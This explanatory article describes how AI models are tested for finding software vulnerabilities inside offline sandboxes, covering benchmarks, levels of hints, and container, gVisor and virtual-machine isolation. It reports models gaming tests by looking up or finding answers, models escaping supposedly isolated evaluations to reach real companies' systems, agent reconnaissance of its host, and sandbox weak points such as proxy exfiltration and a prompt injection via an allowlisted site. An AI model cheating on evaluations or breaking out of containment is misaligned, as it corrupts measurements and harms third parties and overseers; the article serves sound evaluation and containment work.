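# Testing AI models on source code in isolated environments

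## What the test is and why it is run offline

Testing an AI model on source code in an isolated environment measures how well the model can find security flaws in software. An evaluator puts a program and its source code on a machine with no internet access, gives the model tools to work on that machine, and asks it to find a flaw. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run these tests. The companies use the results, among other things, to decide what protections a model needs before release.

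*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the simplest versions of the test, from the spring of 2026. The AI company Anthropic was testing a model that it had released only to selected partners. The researchers started a container with no connection to the internet or to other systems, and placed a running program and its source code inside. They then gave the model a one-paragraph instruction that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. At the end, it either stated that it had found nothing or produced a bug report and an input that triggered the flaw.

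### The program and its flaws

Source code is the human-readable text of a program, as opposed to the compiled file that a computer runs. FFmpeg, a free software library for encoding and decoding video, is a good example because anyone can read its source code and nearly every large video service depends on it.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not allow. Carlini and colleagues report one in the part of FFmpeg that decodes H.264, a common video format. The decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, and the code also uses 65,535 to mark a block that belongs to no slice. The counter that numbers the slices is not limited to that range. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so this causes no problem. But if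 a frame has enough slices for the counter to reach 65,535, the decoder treats an empty entry as a real one, writes outside its proper memory, and crashes.

Until the model reported it, this flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the program's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. It had been in FFmpeg for sixteen years. Human reviewers had missed it, and so had fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes.

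A known vulnerability is one that somebody has already reported or fixed, and its details may be public. For example, people have published walkthroughs for exploiting the Linux flaw CVE-2024-1086. Security writers also use "one-day" or "N-day" for a known vulnerability that is still unpatched on many systems.

A proof of concept is an input or short program that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. For the FFmpeg flaw, a video file that crashes the decoder is enough. An exploit must do more, because it has to use the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

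### The agent and the machine

An agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing commands through tools and reading the results. For example, it might open a file, compile the program, run it on a strange input and read the error message before choosing the next command. The scaffold is the software that runs this loop and gives the model its tools and prompts. In Anthropic's test, the scaffold was Claude Code, the company's programming assistant.

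Scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested the two best models in their study with four scaffolds on the same security exercises. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from solving 17.5% of the exercises to 20% when given a persistent terminal or web search, while GPT-4o did worse with the same additions.

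A container is an isolated set of processes that shares its host's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. Many security benchmarks keep their vulnerable programs in containers made with Docker, a widely used tool. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a layer of software. Cloud companies rely on virtual machines so that customers who have no reason to trust one another can share hardware.

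The difference between containers and virtual machines matters for risky tests, because a flaw in the kernel a container shares with its host could let a model out of the container. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers Docker as the easy way to get started and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

A sandbox is any environment, such as a container or virtual machine, meant to confine what runs inside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a typical example, virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. Network isolation means that the test machine, by design, has no route to the internet or other systems. For example, a virtual machine with no network card, real or simulated, is isolated in this way.

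"Offline" describes the test machine and usually not the model. A large model runs on its company's servers, and only its commands run in the sandbox. In Inspect, the testing software that AISI publishes, the controlling program runs outside the sandbox and sends the agent's commands into it. So even a well-isolated test has one working channel, between the sandbox and the program that controls it.

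### Measurement and containment

Evaluators take the machine offline so that any flaw the agent reports is the model's own finding, and so that nothing the agent does while searching reaches a real system.

A model with internet access can look up the answer to a test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found cases of this when it searched the logs of past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has built it. On the Cybench exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded the answer from a write-up posted online and submitted it. CAISI counted three such cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for the other models it examined. CAISI calls this problem solution contamination, which means that the model obtains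 information that improperly reveals the answer.

Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 0.3% of Cybench logs are affected. That share is small, but a model earns the same point whether it looks up an answer or works it out, and the evaluator can tell which it did only by reading the logs. Without network access, the model cannot look answers up online.

Running the test offline does not remove every shortcut. Anthropic's February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a run in which the model had trouble connecting to the program it was supposed to attack. The model concluded that the program was probably running on the same machine, searched the disk and found the answer in a plain file, which network isolation would not have prevented.

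For containment, AISI classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use, and whether it may execute code), host (whether it can escape onto the underlying computer) and network (which other systems it can contact). A machine can be strictly isolated on one axis but only loosely on another.

Blocking a container's internet access stops an agent inside it from looking up published answers, so look-ups cannot distort the measurement, but this alone may not contain the agent. Suppose an evaluator blocks the internet but leaves the container on the company's internal network, where the agent's commands can still reach a file server. If the agent mistakes the server for part of the exercise, it may copy or delete real files.

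AISI saw a milder form of this with an agent called OpenClaw. The institute blocked all external network access except for internal relays to language models, then told the agent to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the operator's full name and mapped part of the institute's cloud systems. It did reconnaissance and did not escape, but an intruder would want this sort of information first.

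The two purposes can also fail together. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models got out of an isolated test environment and took test solutions from the production database of another company, Hugging Face, so the loss of containment spoiled the measurement.

### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

AI companies release their models with several protections against misuse. They train the models to refuse some requests, use classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) to block others, and monitor for suspicious use. These protections interfere with capability tests. A model that refuses to look for a vulnerability scores zero, the same as one that looks and finds nothing, so the evaluator cannot tell from the score whether the model was unwilling or unable.

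For that reason, Anthropic tested two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025: the production model and a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. OpenAI likewise turns off its production classifiers when estimating a model's maximum cyber capabilities. Testing with safeguards already on would be circular, because OpenAI says it also uses these evaluations to determine which safeguards a model should have once customers can use it.

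"Safeguards off" can mean different things, which affects how to interpret a score. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews a set of evaluations in which the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. OpenAI's models in the July case also had reduced refusals. Outside researchers generally have less control over safeguards. The team behind ExploitGym, an exploit-writing benchmark, used the access programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run for security professionals, and Yan notes that some models still refused some tasks. A low score from such a test may understate what the model can do.

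The unguarded model is not for sale, so its score is limited evidence of the danger from the version that is. But safeguards can fail, and a company that has tested only the guarded model does not know how much it is relying on them.

In these tests, the isolated machine has to prevent harm that a released model's safeguards would otherwise prevent. A released model that tried to attack a real company would have to get past its own training, the classifiers and the people monitoring it. In the test, some or all of these are missing, and the sandbox may be the only barrier left. Anthropic writes that testing without the shipped safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It had just found three cases in which its models reached real companies' systems from supposedly offline tests, and it judged that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what they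 did.

The argument for switching off safeguards during the test only partly applies to monitoring. A classifier that blocks commands changes the score, but testers can run a monitor that only observes them without affecting the result.

Another difficulty is that the sandbox is itself software, so the model may be able to break it too, and this risk grows with the model's skill. During the spring 2026 tests, Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in a virtual machine monitor, the layer that separates a virtual machine from its host. Carlini and colleagues say the model could not turn the vulnerability into a working exploit, though they thought it could conceivably form part of one.

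### From set exercises to unknown flaws

Anthropic says it began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, when it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench. The benchmark has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that a contestant wins by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. Zhang and colleagues took the tasks from four competitions for human teams. In their 2024 trials, the best agents working without hints solved only tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. One of the scaffolds in that study included web search, so such tests were not yet always run offline.

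Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) shows that the company was already scoring Claude on capture-the-flag tasks in 2024, so the February date needs some qualification. On one set of tasks from high-school competitions, Claude went from solving less than a quarter to nearly all of them within a year. The February 2025 result was modest and came from a harder set, Cybench. Anthropic ran 34 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and the new model solved 15 of them at least once, against 14 for its predecessor. In judging risk, the company gave the benchmark little weight and relied more on exercises it had commissioned. By July 2025, according to Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), its tests ranged from single tasks to simulations of whole networks.

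Capture-the-flag tasks use deliberately planted flaws, often in small programs, and write-ups tend to appear after the competition. Later benchmarks drew on real code. CyberGym, for example, contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, and according to Yan, its codebases average about 390,000 lines.

By the spring of 2026, the strongest models were becoming too capable for the older tests. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Anthropic found that the model scored close to the maximum on most of its benchmarks. Anthropic also had reason to move on from these benchmarks because a model may remember a known flaw. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of old Linux vulnerabilities, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases,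 including CVE-2024-1086.

So by April 2026 the team had turned to zero-days in current software. The training data cannot have described a flaw that nobody knew about, and the maintainers get a bug report. But outsiders can check very little, because at the time of writing maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, and Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of the rest. They conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

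Benchmarks of known flaws remained in use alongside the new method. Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Mythos 5, included CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting a known browser flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (May 2026) studied exploitation, the harder stage, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* because what had worried them most about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks.

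## Choosing the program and what the model is given

An evaluator setting up one of these tests picks a program, then decides how much to tell the model about it. Both choices affect the score, sometimes by tens of percentage points, so the same model can score very differently on two benchmarks.

### Known and unknown flaws

When a program has a known vulnerability, the evaluator can check a model's answer using two copies of the program, one from before the patch (the code change that fixes the flaw) and one from after. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent's input as a success only if it crashes the earlier copy and not the later one. A computer can run this check on thousands of attempts, and the scores are comparable because every model faces the same flaws.

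Evaluators have no answer key for unknown vulnerabilities. If a search finds nothing, the evaluator can't tell whether the model missed a flaw or the program had none. The result is a count of findings, which depends on how many programs the evaluator had the resources to search. Wang and colleagues also ran agents on 431 open-source projects without pointing them to any particular flaw, and found 25 zero-days.

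An evaluator can also give the model a goal without choosing which vulnerability it should find, as the security company Irregular does in its FrontierCyber tests. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model gets a security objective that the testers can verify, but nobody has planted a vulnerability or laid out a route to the objective. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had a success rate of 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, and it solved none of the hardest. Because it did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the labels are at most a rough guide to difficulty.

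Sometimes the model helps choose what it is tested on. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel and asked it to pick those it might be able to exploit. It picked 40, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. It may therefore have exploited as few as a fifth of the flaws on the original list.

### The program

Most of these benchmarks use open-source programs written in C or C++. The flaws usually involve memory safety, meaning that a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, as in the FFmpeg example. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on such flaws because so much critical software uses these languages, and experts have audited it so often that the easy flaws are gone. Memory flaws are also easy to confirm. An evaluator can compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stops the program and prints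 an error report when it misuses memory.

Many other flaws cause no crash. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, uses flaws for which software projects had paid outsiders a reward, or bounty. One was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete another user's project because the code did not check who had made the request. The program keeps running normally, so a sanitizer would report nothing, and the evaluator needs a check written specifically to confirm that the project is gone. The paper describes adding each flaw as very labour-intensive, which helps explain why BountyBench has 40 flaws, compared with 1,507 in CyberGym.

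CyberGym could grow so large because its flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and keeps the inputs that crash them. But Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *SEC-bench Pro* that these programs run inside a fuzzing harness, a small wrapper that passes raw bytes to one part of the code, so an agent can succeed by altering bytes without understanding the wider program. A collection built from OSS-Fuzz also leaves out flaws that fuzzers miss, such as the one in FFmpeg.

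Lee and colleagues used three much larger targets: the Linux kernel, V8 (which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and SpiderMonkey, its counterpart in Firefox. Given the same kind of information in each case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 77.4% of the flaws in Linux, 47.6% in V8 and 44.2% in SpiderMonkey. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to how an input reaches the flaw. A program calls the kernel through a fixed set of commands, so the agent has to find the right commands and their order. V8 and SpiderMonkey compile the JavaScript they receive, so the agent has to write JavaScript that steers the compiler into an unusual state.

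Linux is no longer the easiest target when the task is exploitation. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 exploited 27 of 185 V8 flaws (15%) and 22 of 193 Linux flaws (11%). Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the V8 flaws and 6% of the Linux flaws. The two benchmarks use different flaws, so the comparison is loose, but a program whose flaws are easy to trigger may still be hard to exploit.

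### From least help to most

Evaluators can test a model at several levels, each giving it more information than the last. CyberGym has four, from the code alone to the code plus a full account of the flaw and its fix. Other benchmarks use levels in between or beyond these.

An invented example shows what each step leaves for the agent to do. Suppose an open-source photo viewer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the photographer's name, which each photo file can include. The viewer checks that the name fits when it opens a file in the current format, but not when it opens one in an older format that few people still use. An old-format file with a 200-byte name makes the viewer write past the end of the space and crash.

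An agent given only the compiled program sees machine instructions without comments and often without function names. It has to work out, for example, that one stretch of instructions copies a name without first checking the name's length. An outsider examining proprietary software is in the same position.

**With the source code**, the agent can now read the function that copies the name and notice the missing check. But it can't be sure that an old-format file ever reaches that function, because another part of the viewer might reject the file first. A reviewer who has the code but can't run the program has the same difficulty.

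**The source code and a running copy.** The agent makes an old-format file with a long name, opens it in the viewer and sees the crash. This is how a researcher or an attacker looks for zero-days in an open-source program, and it is the lowest level in CyberGym. The search can be very large. In the *CyberGym-E2E* collection (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), the median project has 613,227 lines of code and the median fix changes seven lines.

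The evaluator might tell the agent **the type of flaw and its rough location**, for example a write past the end of a buffer, somewhere in the code that opens files. A company gives a similar brief when it hires an auditor to check one component for one kind of problem.

The agent may be given **a description of the flaw**, such as "The old-format reader does not check the length of the photographer's name" for the photo viewer. It then has to find the code and build a valid file that triggers the crash. Public vulnerability reports often include such a description but no working proof of concept. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from such reports.

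A **crash trace** lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, with file names and line numbers. With it, the agent can go straight to the line that copies the name. A developer who receives a thorough bug report has the same information.

**The patch.** In this example, the patch adds a line that rejects old-format names longer than 64 bytes. An agent that reads it learns where the flaw is and what triggers it, and then only needs a file with a longer name. Attackers do the same when a fix is public but many users have not installed it. The project's change history can reveal similar information. It might contain the old change that left out the check or, if the evaluator doesn't cut the history off early enough, the fix itself.

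The evaluator can give the agent a proof of concept, such as a photo file that crashes an image viewer. The agent then doesn't have to find the flaw, so its task is to exploit or repair it. Maintainers who receive such a file face the same questions of how serious the flaw is and how to fix it.

### Where the main benchmarks stand

CyberGym-E2E has a harder setting and an easier one. In the "end-to-end" setting, the agent gets only the code and the tools to build and run it. It must find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it and write a patch that leaves the program working. In the "patch-only" setting, the agent is given a proof of concept and the crash log and only has to write the patch.

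BountyBench divides the work into three tasks. In Detect, the agent has to show that some flaw exists. It gets the code, access to the running program and, for Lunary, the logins of two users. In Exploit, it also gets details of a particular flaw and a program that checks whether its attack worked. In Patch, it has to repair the flaw.

In SEC-bench Pro, the agent is told which source files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, but not the cause, and it gets no proof of concept. Lee and colleagues chose this design because they think most benchmarks reveal too much. CyberGym's descriptions, for example, can name the faulty function. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure how well a model finds flaws, but CyberGym's main setting measures reproduction, which security staff also have to do. And an agent in SEC-bench Pro is still told that a flaw of a certain type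 is there, which a real bug hunter would not know.

CyberGym's main setting gives the agent the unpatched code, a running copy and a description of the flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard that ranks agents in this setting. The best result in the original study was 22.0%, by GPT-5 in 2025. Anthropic reported 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites other work for the highest figure, 84.5%, by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 running in Claude Code.

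The two exploitation benchmarks give the agent different kinds of help. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides a short description, the patch, the project's change history up to and including the fix, and nine ready-made builds of the program, five with the flaw and four without. It does not provide a proof of concept, so the agent must trigger the flaw before exploiting it. This setup imitates the period just after a browser maker publishes a fix. The benchmark scores 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty line to running code of the attacker's choice.

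In ExploitGym, the agent gets a proof of concept, a written description of the flaw, the source code, the build scripts and settings, the compiled program, and a script that starts the program the way the target runs it. The package for each flaw also includes the patch, but ExploitGym withholds it by default. ExploitGym also compiles ordinary applications without sanitizers, because a sanitizer stops the program at its first misuse of memory, which is where an exploit begins.

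The table is ordered roughly from least help to most. Several of the highest scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran its exploitation tests with production safeguards turned off.

| Benchmark | Size | Given besides the source code | Required output | Highest reported score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E, end-to-end | 920 flaws, 139 projects | Build environment | Crashing input and working patch, for any flaw | 65.9%, GPT-5.4 | Shi and colleagues |
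| BountyBench, Detect | 25 systems, 40 bounties | Running program, logins where needed | Working attack on any flaw | 5.0%, three agents tied | Zhang and colleagues |
| SEC-bench Pro | 344 flaws, 3 targets | Running copy, source location, flaw type, expected error | Input that triggers the target flaw | 85.4%, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| CyberGym, main setting | 1,507 flaws, 188 projects | Running copy, description | Input that triggers the target flaw | 84.5%, GLM-5.3 | Tian and colleagues |
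| BountyBench, Exploit | 25 systems, 40 bounties | Running program, details of the flaw, success check | Working attack on that flaw | 67.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Zhang and colleagues |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | Builds, description, patch, change history | Up to 16 capabilities, ending in code execution | 100%, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in applications, V8 and Linux | Builds, description, proof of concept | Exploit that retrieves a hidden flag | 42.4%, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |

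The BountyBench scores come from models of early 2025 and say little about current ones.

### How much the help is worth

BountyBench gives a direct comparison because the same agents worked on the same systems with and without help. A scaffold running Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 67.5% of the Exploit tasks and 5.0% of the Detect tasks. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents only which category of flaw to look for, the total bounty value of their successes on Detect rose from $5,855 to $10,275.

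In CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a working patch for 82.3% of the flaws when it was given the proof of concept and crash log, but completed 19.2% of the tasks when it also had to find the flaw. Newer models have closed much of this gap. On the enlarged benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% with the proof of concept and crash log and 65.9% without them. Patching was already strong and has improved only slightly, so most of the recent gain has come from models getting better at finding flaws.

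Shi and colleagues' 65.9% counts any real flaw that the agent finds and fixes. They also checked whether the agent's patch stopped the crash they had on file, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.2% on that measure. In about two thirds of its successes, the model had fixed some other flaw. Those fixes are just as useful to a researcher looking for zero-days, but an evaluator who counted only the flaw on file would report a score one third as high.

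Spending limits also affect the results. Shi and colleagues gave each attempt 90 minutes and $10 of model use. Claude Opus 4.6, which costs more per word than the other models, scored 37.9% under these limits and 62.6% without the $10 cap.

The same caution applies to the rise in ExploitGym scores. In the original tests, which had a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview did best, with 157 working exploits from 898 flaws, or about 17%. OpenAI's 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra comes from a run without the benchmark's six-hour limit. OpenAI says the six-hour limit made little difference because the model is fast, but a fast model still gains from having more than two hours.

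Even the perfect score on ExploitBench is less conclusive than it looks, because GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on a version OpenAI built from 20 serious V8 flaws that came to light between June and August 2026. Some of these newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so the highest achievable score may be below 100%. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on this version, but OpenAI attributes that to a cap on the number of steps and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits.

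Evaluators therefore have a practical reason to change how much they tell models as the models improve. Zhang and colleagues found that many of their agents tied near zero without hints, and that giving more information separated the strong agents from the weak. They expected that once scores with full information approached the maximum, giving less information would separate agents better. The best scores in CyberGym's main setting have risen from about a fifth to more than four fifths, so it is nearing that point. An evaluator comparing the strongest models can learn more by withholding the description.

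### When there is no source code

Much important software is proprietary, including some widely used browsers and operating systems. The owner has the source code and can test it in the same way as an open-source program. An outside evaluator has only the compiled program, usually in "stripped" form, without the names that programmers gave to functions and variables.

Carlini and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. Mythos Preview first reverse-engineered the program, working backwards from the machine instructions to plausible source code. The researchers then gave the model the reconstructed code and the original program and asked it to look for vulnerabilities, checking against the original where appropriate. As with open-source projects, they ran the agent many times over different parts of the code.

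The original matters because the reconstruction is a guess. In the photo viewer, the model might reconstruct the name-copying function correctly but miss a length check elsewhere, and then report a flaw that the real viewer does not have. It could also add a check by mistake and so hide a real flaw. Running the suspect file in the original viewer would expose the false report, but nothing would prompt the model to look again for the hidden flaw.

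Without the real source code, the evaluator also cannot rebuild the program with a sanitizer, so small memory errors that don't crash the program are easier to miss. The evaluator also has no patch history to use as an answer key unless the owner shares it.

A low score on a closed program could therefore mean that the model reconstructed the code badly or searched it badly. SRE-Bench helps separate the two because it tests whether a model can work out the core logic of a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first try, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. When each model had up to four tries at a task, Astra reached 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. On these figures, reconstruction is becoming a smaller obstacle for the strongest models, although finding a program's flaws takes more than understanding what it does.

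Carlini and colleagues say they used their method to find vulnerabilities and exploits in closed-source browsers and operating systems. These included ways to crash servers remotely, flaws in phone firmware that gave full control of the device, and chains of flaws that let an ordinary desktop user gain higher privileges. The team did all the analysis offline and followed each owner's bug bounty rules. As of April 2026, none of the flaws had a public patch, so the team published cryptographic fingerprints of two documents, which will let readers confirm later that the documents already existed.

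## Building the isolated machine

Once the evaluator has chosen a program, the agent needs a machine where it can compile the program, run it and try to break it without reaching anything else. AISI wrote its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit because the sandboxes then available for AI tests were too limited. Some could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to files. The toolkit can run Docker containers and virtual machines, and it can use Kubernetes to spread containers across many computers. CAISI and the research groups METR and Apollo Research have adopted it.

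The toolkit includes a protocol that helps evaluators decide how much tooling, host and network isolation a test needs. AISI says its main concern for now is that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure, but it increasingly runs tests that ask an agent to escape.

### Tools

The weakest setting runs the agent's tools directly on the evaluator's computer. In Inspect, this option is called "local", and AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, labels it "no sandbox". It needs no setup, which is convenient for harmless tasks. METR blocks it on Hawk, its platform for running Inspect tests. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that the agent's commands would otherwise have access to the files and credentials of the program that controls the test.

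Source-code tests usually give the agent a command line inside the sandbox so that it can compile, debug and fuzz the program. An evaluator can also give every model the same set of tools. ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, provides six: one returns the instructions, one runs commands, three handle files and one grades an attempt. Using the same set makes models easier to compare but adds little isolation here, because the command tool runs any command the agent writes.

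The strictest setting lets the agent read files but not run anything. Very little can go wrong, but the test becomes a code review. Evaluators who want the agent to trigger a flaw have to loosen the tool restrictions and rely on the other two axes.

Some tools also run outside the sandbox even though they appear to run inside it. In Inspect, a tool's own code runs in the controlling program, and only the commands it sends to the container run there. A custom tool that downloads a file therefore uses the evaluator's internet connection, even if the container has none. Web search and similar tools offered by AI companies run on the companies' servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR advises evaluators to treat turning on such a tool as giving the agent network access.

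### Host

Programs use system calls to have the kernel do things such as open a file or start another program. The three main kinds of sandbox differ in what handles those calls.

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the program's system calls. Containers start quickly and slow programs down very little, and most benchmarks already come as container images, which are packaged copies of a file system and its software. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists ways to harden a container: removing the special powers that Linux gives to administrators, making the file system read-only, limiting memory and the number of processes, and blocking system calls that the agent doesn't need. Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default. These measures give the agent fewer ways to attack the kernel, but the container still shares that kernel with the host.

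A configuration mistake can also break a container's isolation, even if the kernel has no flaws. If the agent can write to a folder on the host, it might edit the test's configuration file and give later runs more privileges. Inspect therefore blocks writable shared folders by default, but AISI warns that a container with special privileges or access to Docker's control channel can still reach the host.

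gVisor is a program that sits between a container and the host's kernel and handles most system calls itself. An exploit written for a flaw in the Linux kernel reaches gVisor's separately written code instead, so an attacker would first have to break gVisor. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about normal speed under gVisor, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Compiling a large C program involves opening thousands of small files, so builds are likely to suffer. A fuzzer that repeatedly calls one function in memory should be much less affected.

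A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes control of that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it needs a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or in the simulated devices, such as disks and network cards. Anthropic points out that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends on the quality of this code. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously. Firecracker is a monitor that leaves out most simulated devices so that there is less to attack.

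| | Ordinary container | Container with gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers system calls | The host's kernel | gVisor, a program on the host | The machine's own kernel |
| What an agent must break to get out | The host's kernel or the container software | gVisor, then the part of the host's kernel it can reach | The virtual machine monitor or a simulated device |
| Strength, according to Anthropic | Depends on the setup | Excellent if set up correctly | Excellent if set up correctly |
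| Slowdown, according to Anthropic | Low | Medium to high | High |

The "high" in the last column covers a wide range. Starting a virtual machine need not take much time or memory. Firecracker can do it in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Other drawbacks depend on the product. In the Nitro virtual machines that METR uses on Amazon's cloud, 32-bit programs don't run, and a debugger can attach only to a program it started. These restrictions could lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to its skill.

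METR also measured a slowdown in Kata, another type of virtual machine. With half a processor, a loop that started one program after another made about 35 starts a second on the strictest network setting and about 410 on the most open one. The strict setting records every program start before allowing it, so the delay comes from the monitoring, not the virtual machine. With 64 loops running at once, the difference disappeared. The delay would most affect an agent that tests a program by relaunching it for each new input.

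Some targets require a virtual machine. If the agent's task is to attack the Linux kernel, for example, an ordinary container won't do, because it shares the host's kernel and the agent would be attacking the host. For other targets, the choice of isolation depends on how capable the model is and how many of its safeguards are off. Hawk's "strict" level uses Nitro virtual machines where they are available and gVisor otherwise. If it can't provide either, the run stops with an error instead of falling back on an ordinary container.

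### Network

An evaluator can accidentally leave the internet connection open, which is the weakest setting. When Inspect writes the Docker configuration, it turns the network off. But an evaluator who supplies a configuration, perhaps only to add a memory limit, replaces Inspect's version completely, and Docker allows internet access by default. AISI tells users to include the line that turns the network off in their own configuration.

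An allowlist is stricter. The agent's requests go through a proxy, a server that forwards only requests to approved sites. This is useful if the agent has to download packages or test a particular website. Hawk's proxy normally accepts only requests that fetch something, and logs them. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* notes that an agent can still send data out by putting it in the address it requests.

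A site on the allowlist may also do more than the evaluator intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case from Cowork, its assistant for office work. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account on those servers. Anthropic now regards each entry on an allowlist as permission to use everything the site offers. It also found that the weak point was the proxy it had written itself, while gVisor and the virtual machine monitor had been dependable.

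On an internal network, the test's containers can contact one another but nothing outside. An evaluator needs this setup if the agent must attack a server over a network. Hawk also prevents an agent from reaching the machines of other attempts running at the same time.

The next step up is a container or virtual machine with no network. This is enough for testing a program that reads files, such as a video decoder, and it removes the proxy as a possible weak point. An air gap cuts off the whole installation, including the program that controls the test, so the model's weights have to be inside as well.

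Even a closed network can reveal who runs it. One agent identified AISI from inside a restricted sandbox because the institute's name appeared in domain names and security certificates. The builder of a test machine can replace such names with neutral ones.

### How the model reaches the machine

Evaluators can connect an offline sandbox to a model on its company's servers by putting the scaffold outside the sandbox or inside it.

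When the scaffold runs outside the sandbox, as it usually does in Inspect, it sends the conversation to the model's provider, runs the returned command in the sandbox, and adds the output to the conversation. The sandbox therefore needs no internet connection or credentials for the model.

This design still has a weak point, because a program with internet access reads whatever the sandbox produces. AISI says an agent might one day try to attack Inspect's own code through this output, and says it is considering how to prevent that.

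The scaffold goes inside the sandbox when the evaluator wants to test a finished product that includes its own scaffold, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The product is built to contact its company's servers, so the sandbox needs a relay. AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes Inspect's relay. A small server inside the sandbox accepts requests only from programs in the same sandbox and passes them to Inspect, which calls the model from outside.

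An agent that writes its own requests to the model could ask for tools run by the model's provider, such as web search, and so reach the internet from a machine without a network. Inspect withholds these tools unless the evaluator allows them. It logs a warning when it withholds one, because the evaluator otherwise couldn't tell a missing tool from one that the model chose not to use. Images and documents must be included in the request, because a link would make a computer outside the sandbox fetch the file.

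A faulty relay can also make a model look worse than it is. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) found in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that Claude Code used a second, smaller model to check each command before running it. Their relay had no route to that model, so each check timed out after about 120 seconds, and the command then ran anyway. The agent's record showed nothing unusual, and they found the cause only in the relay's log. Large projects lost the most time because they need many commands. Inspect's relay avoids this by sending any request for an unknown model to the model under test.

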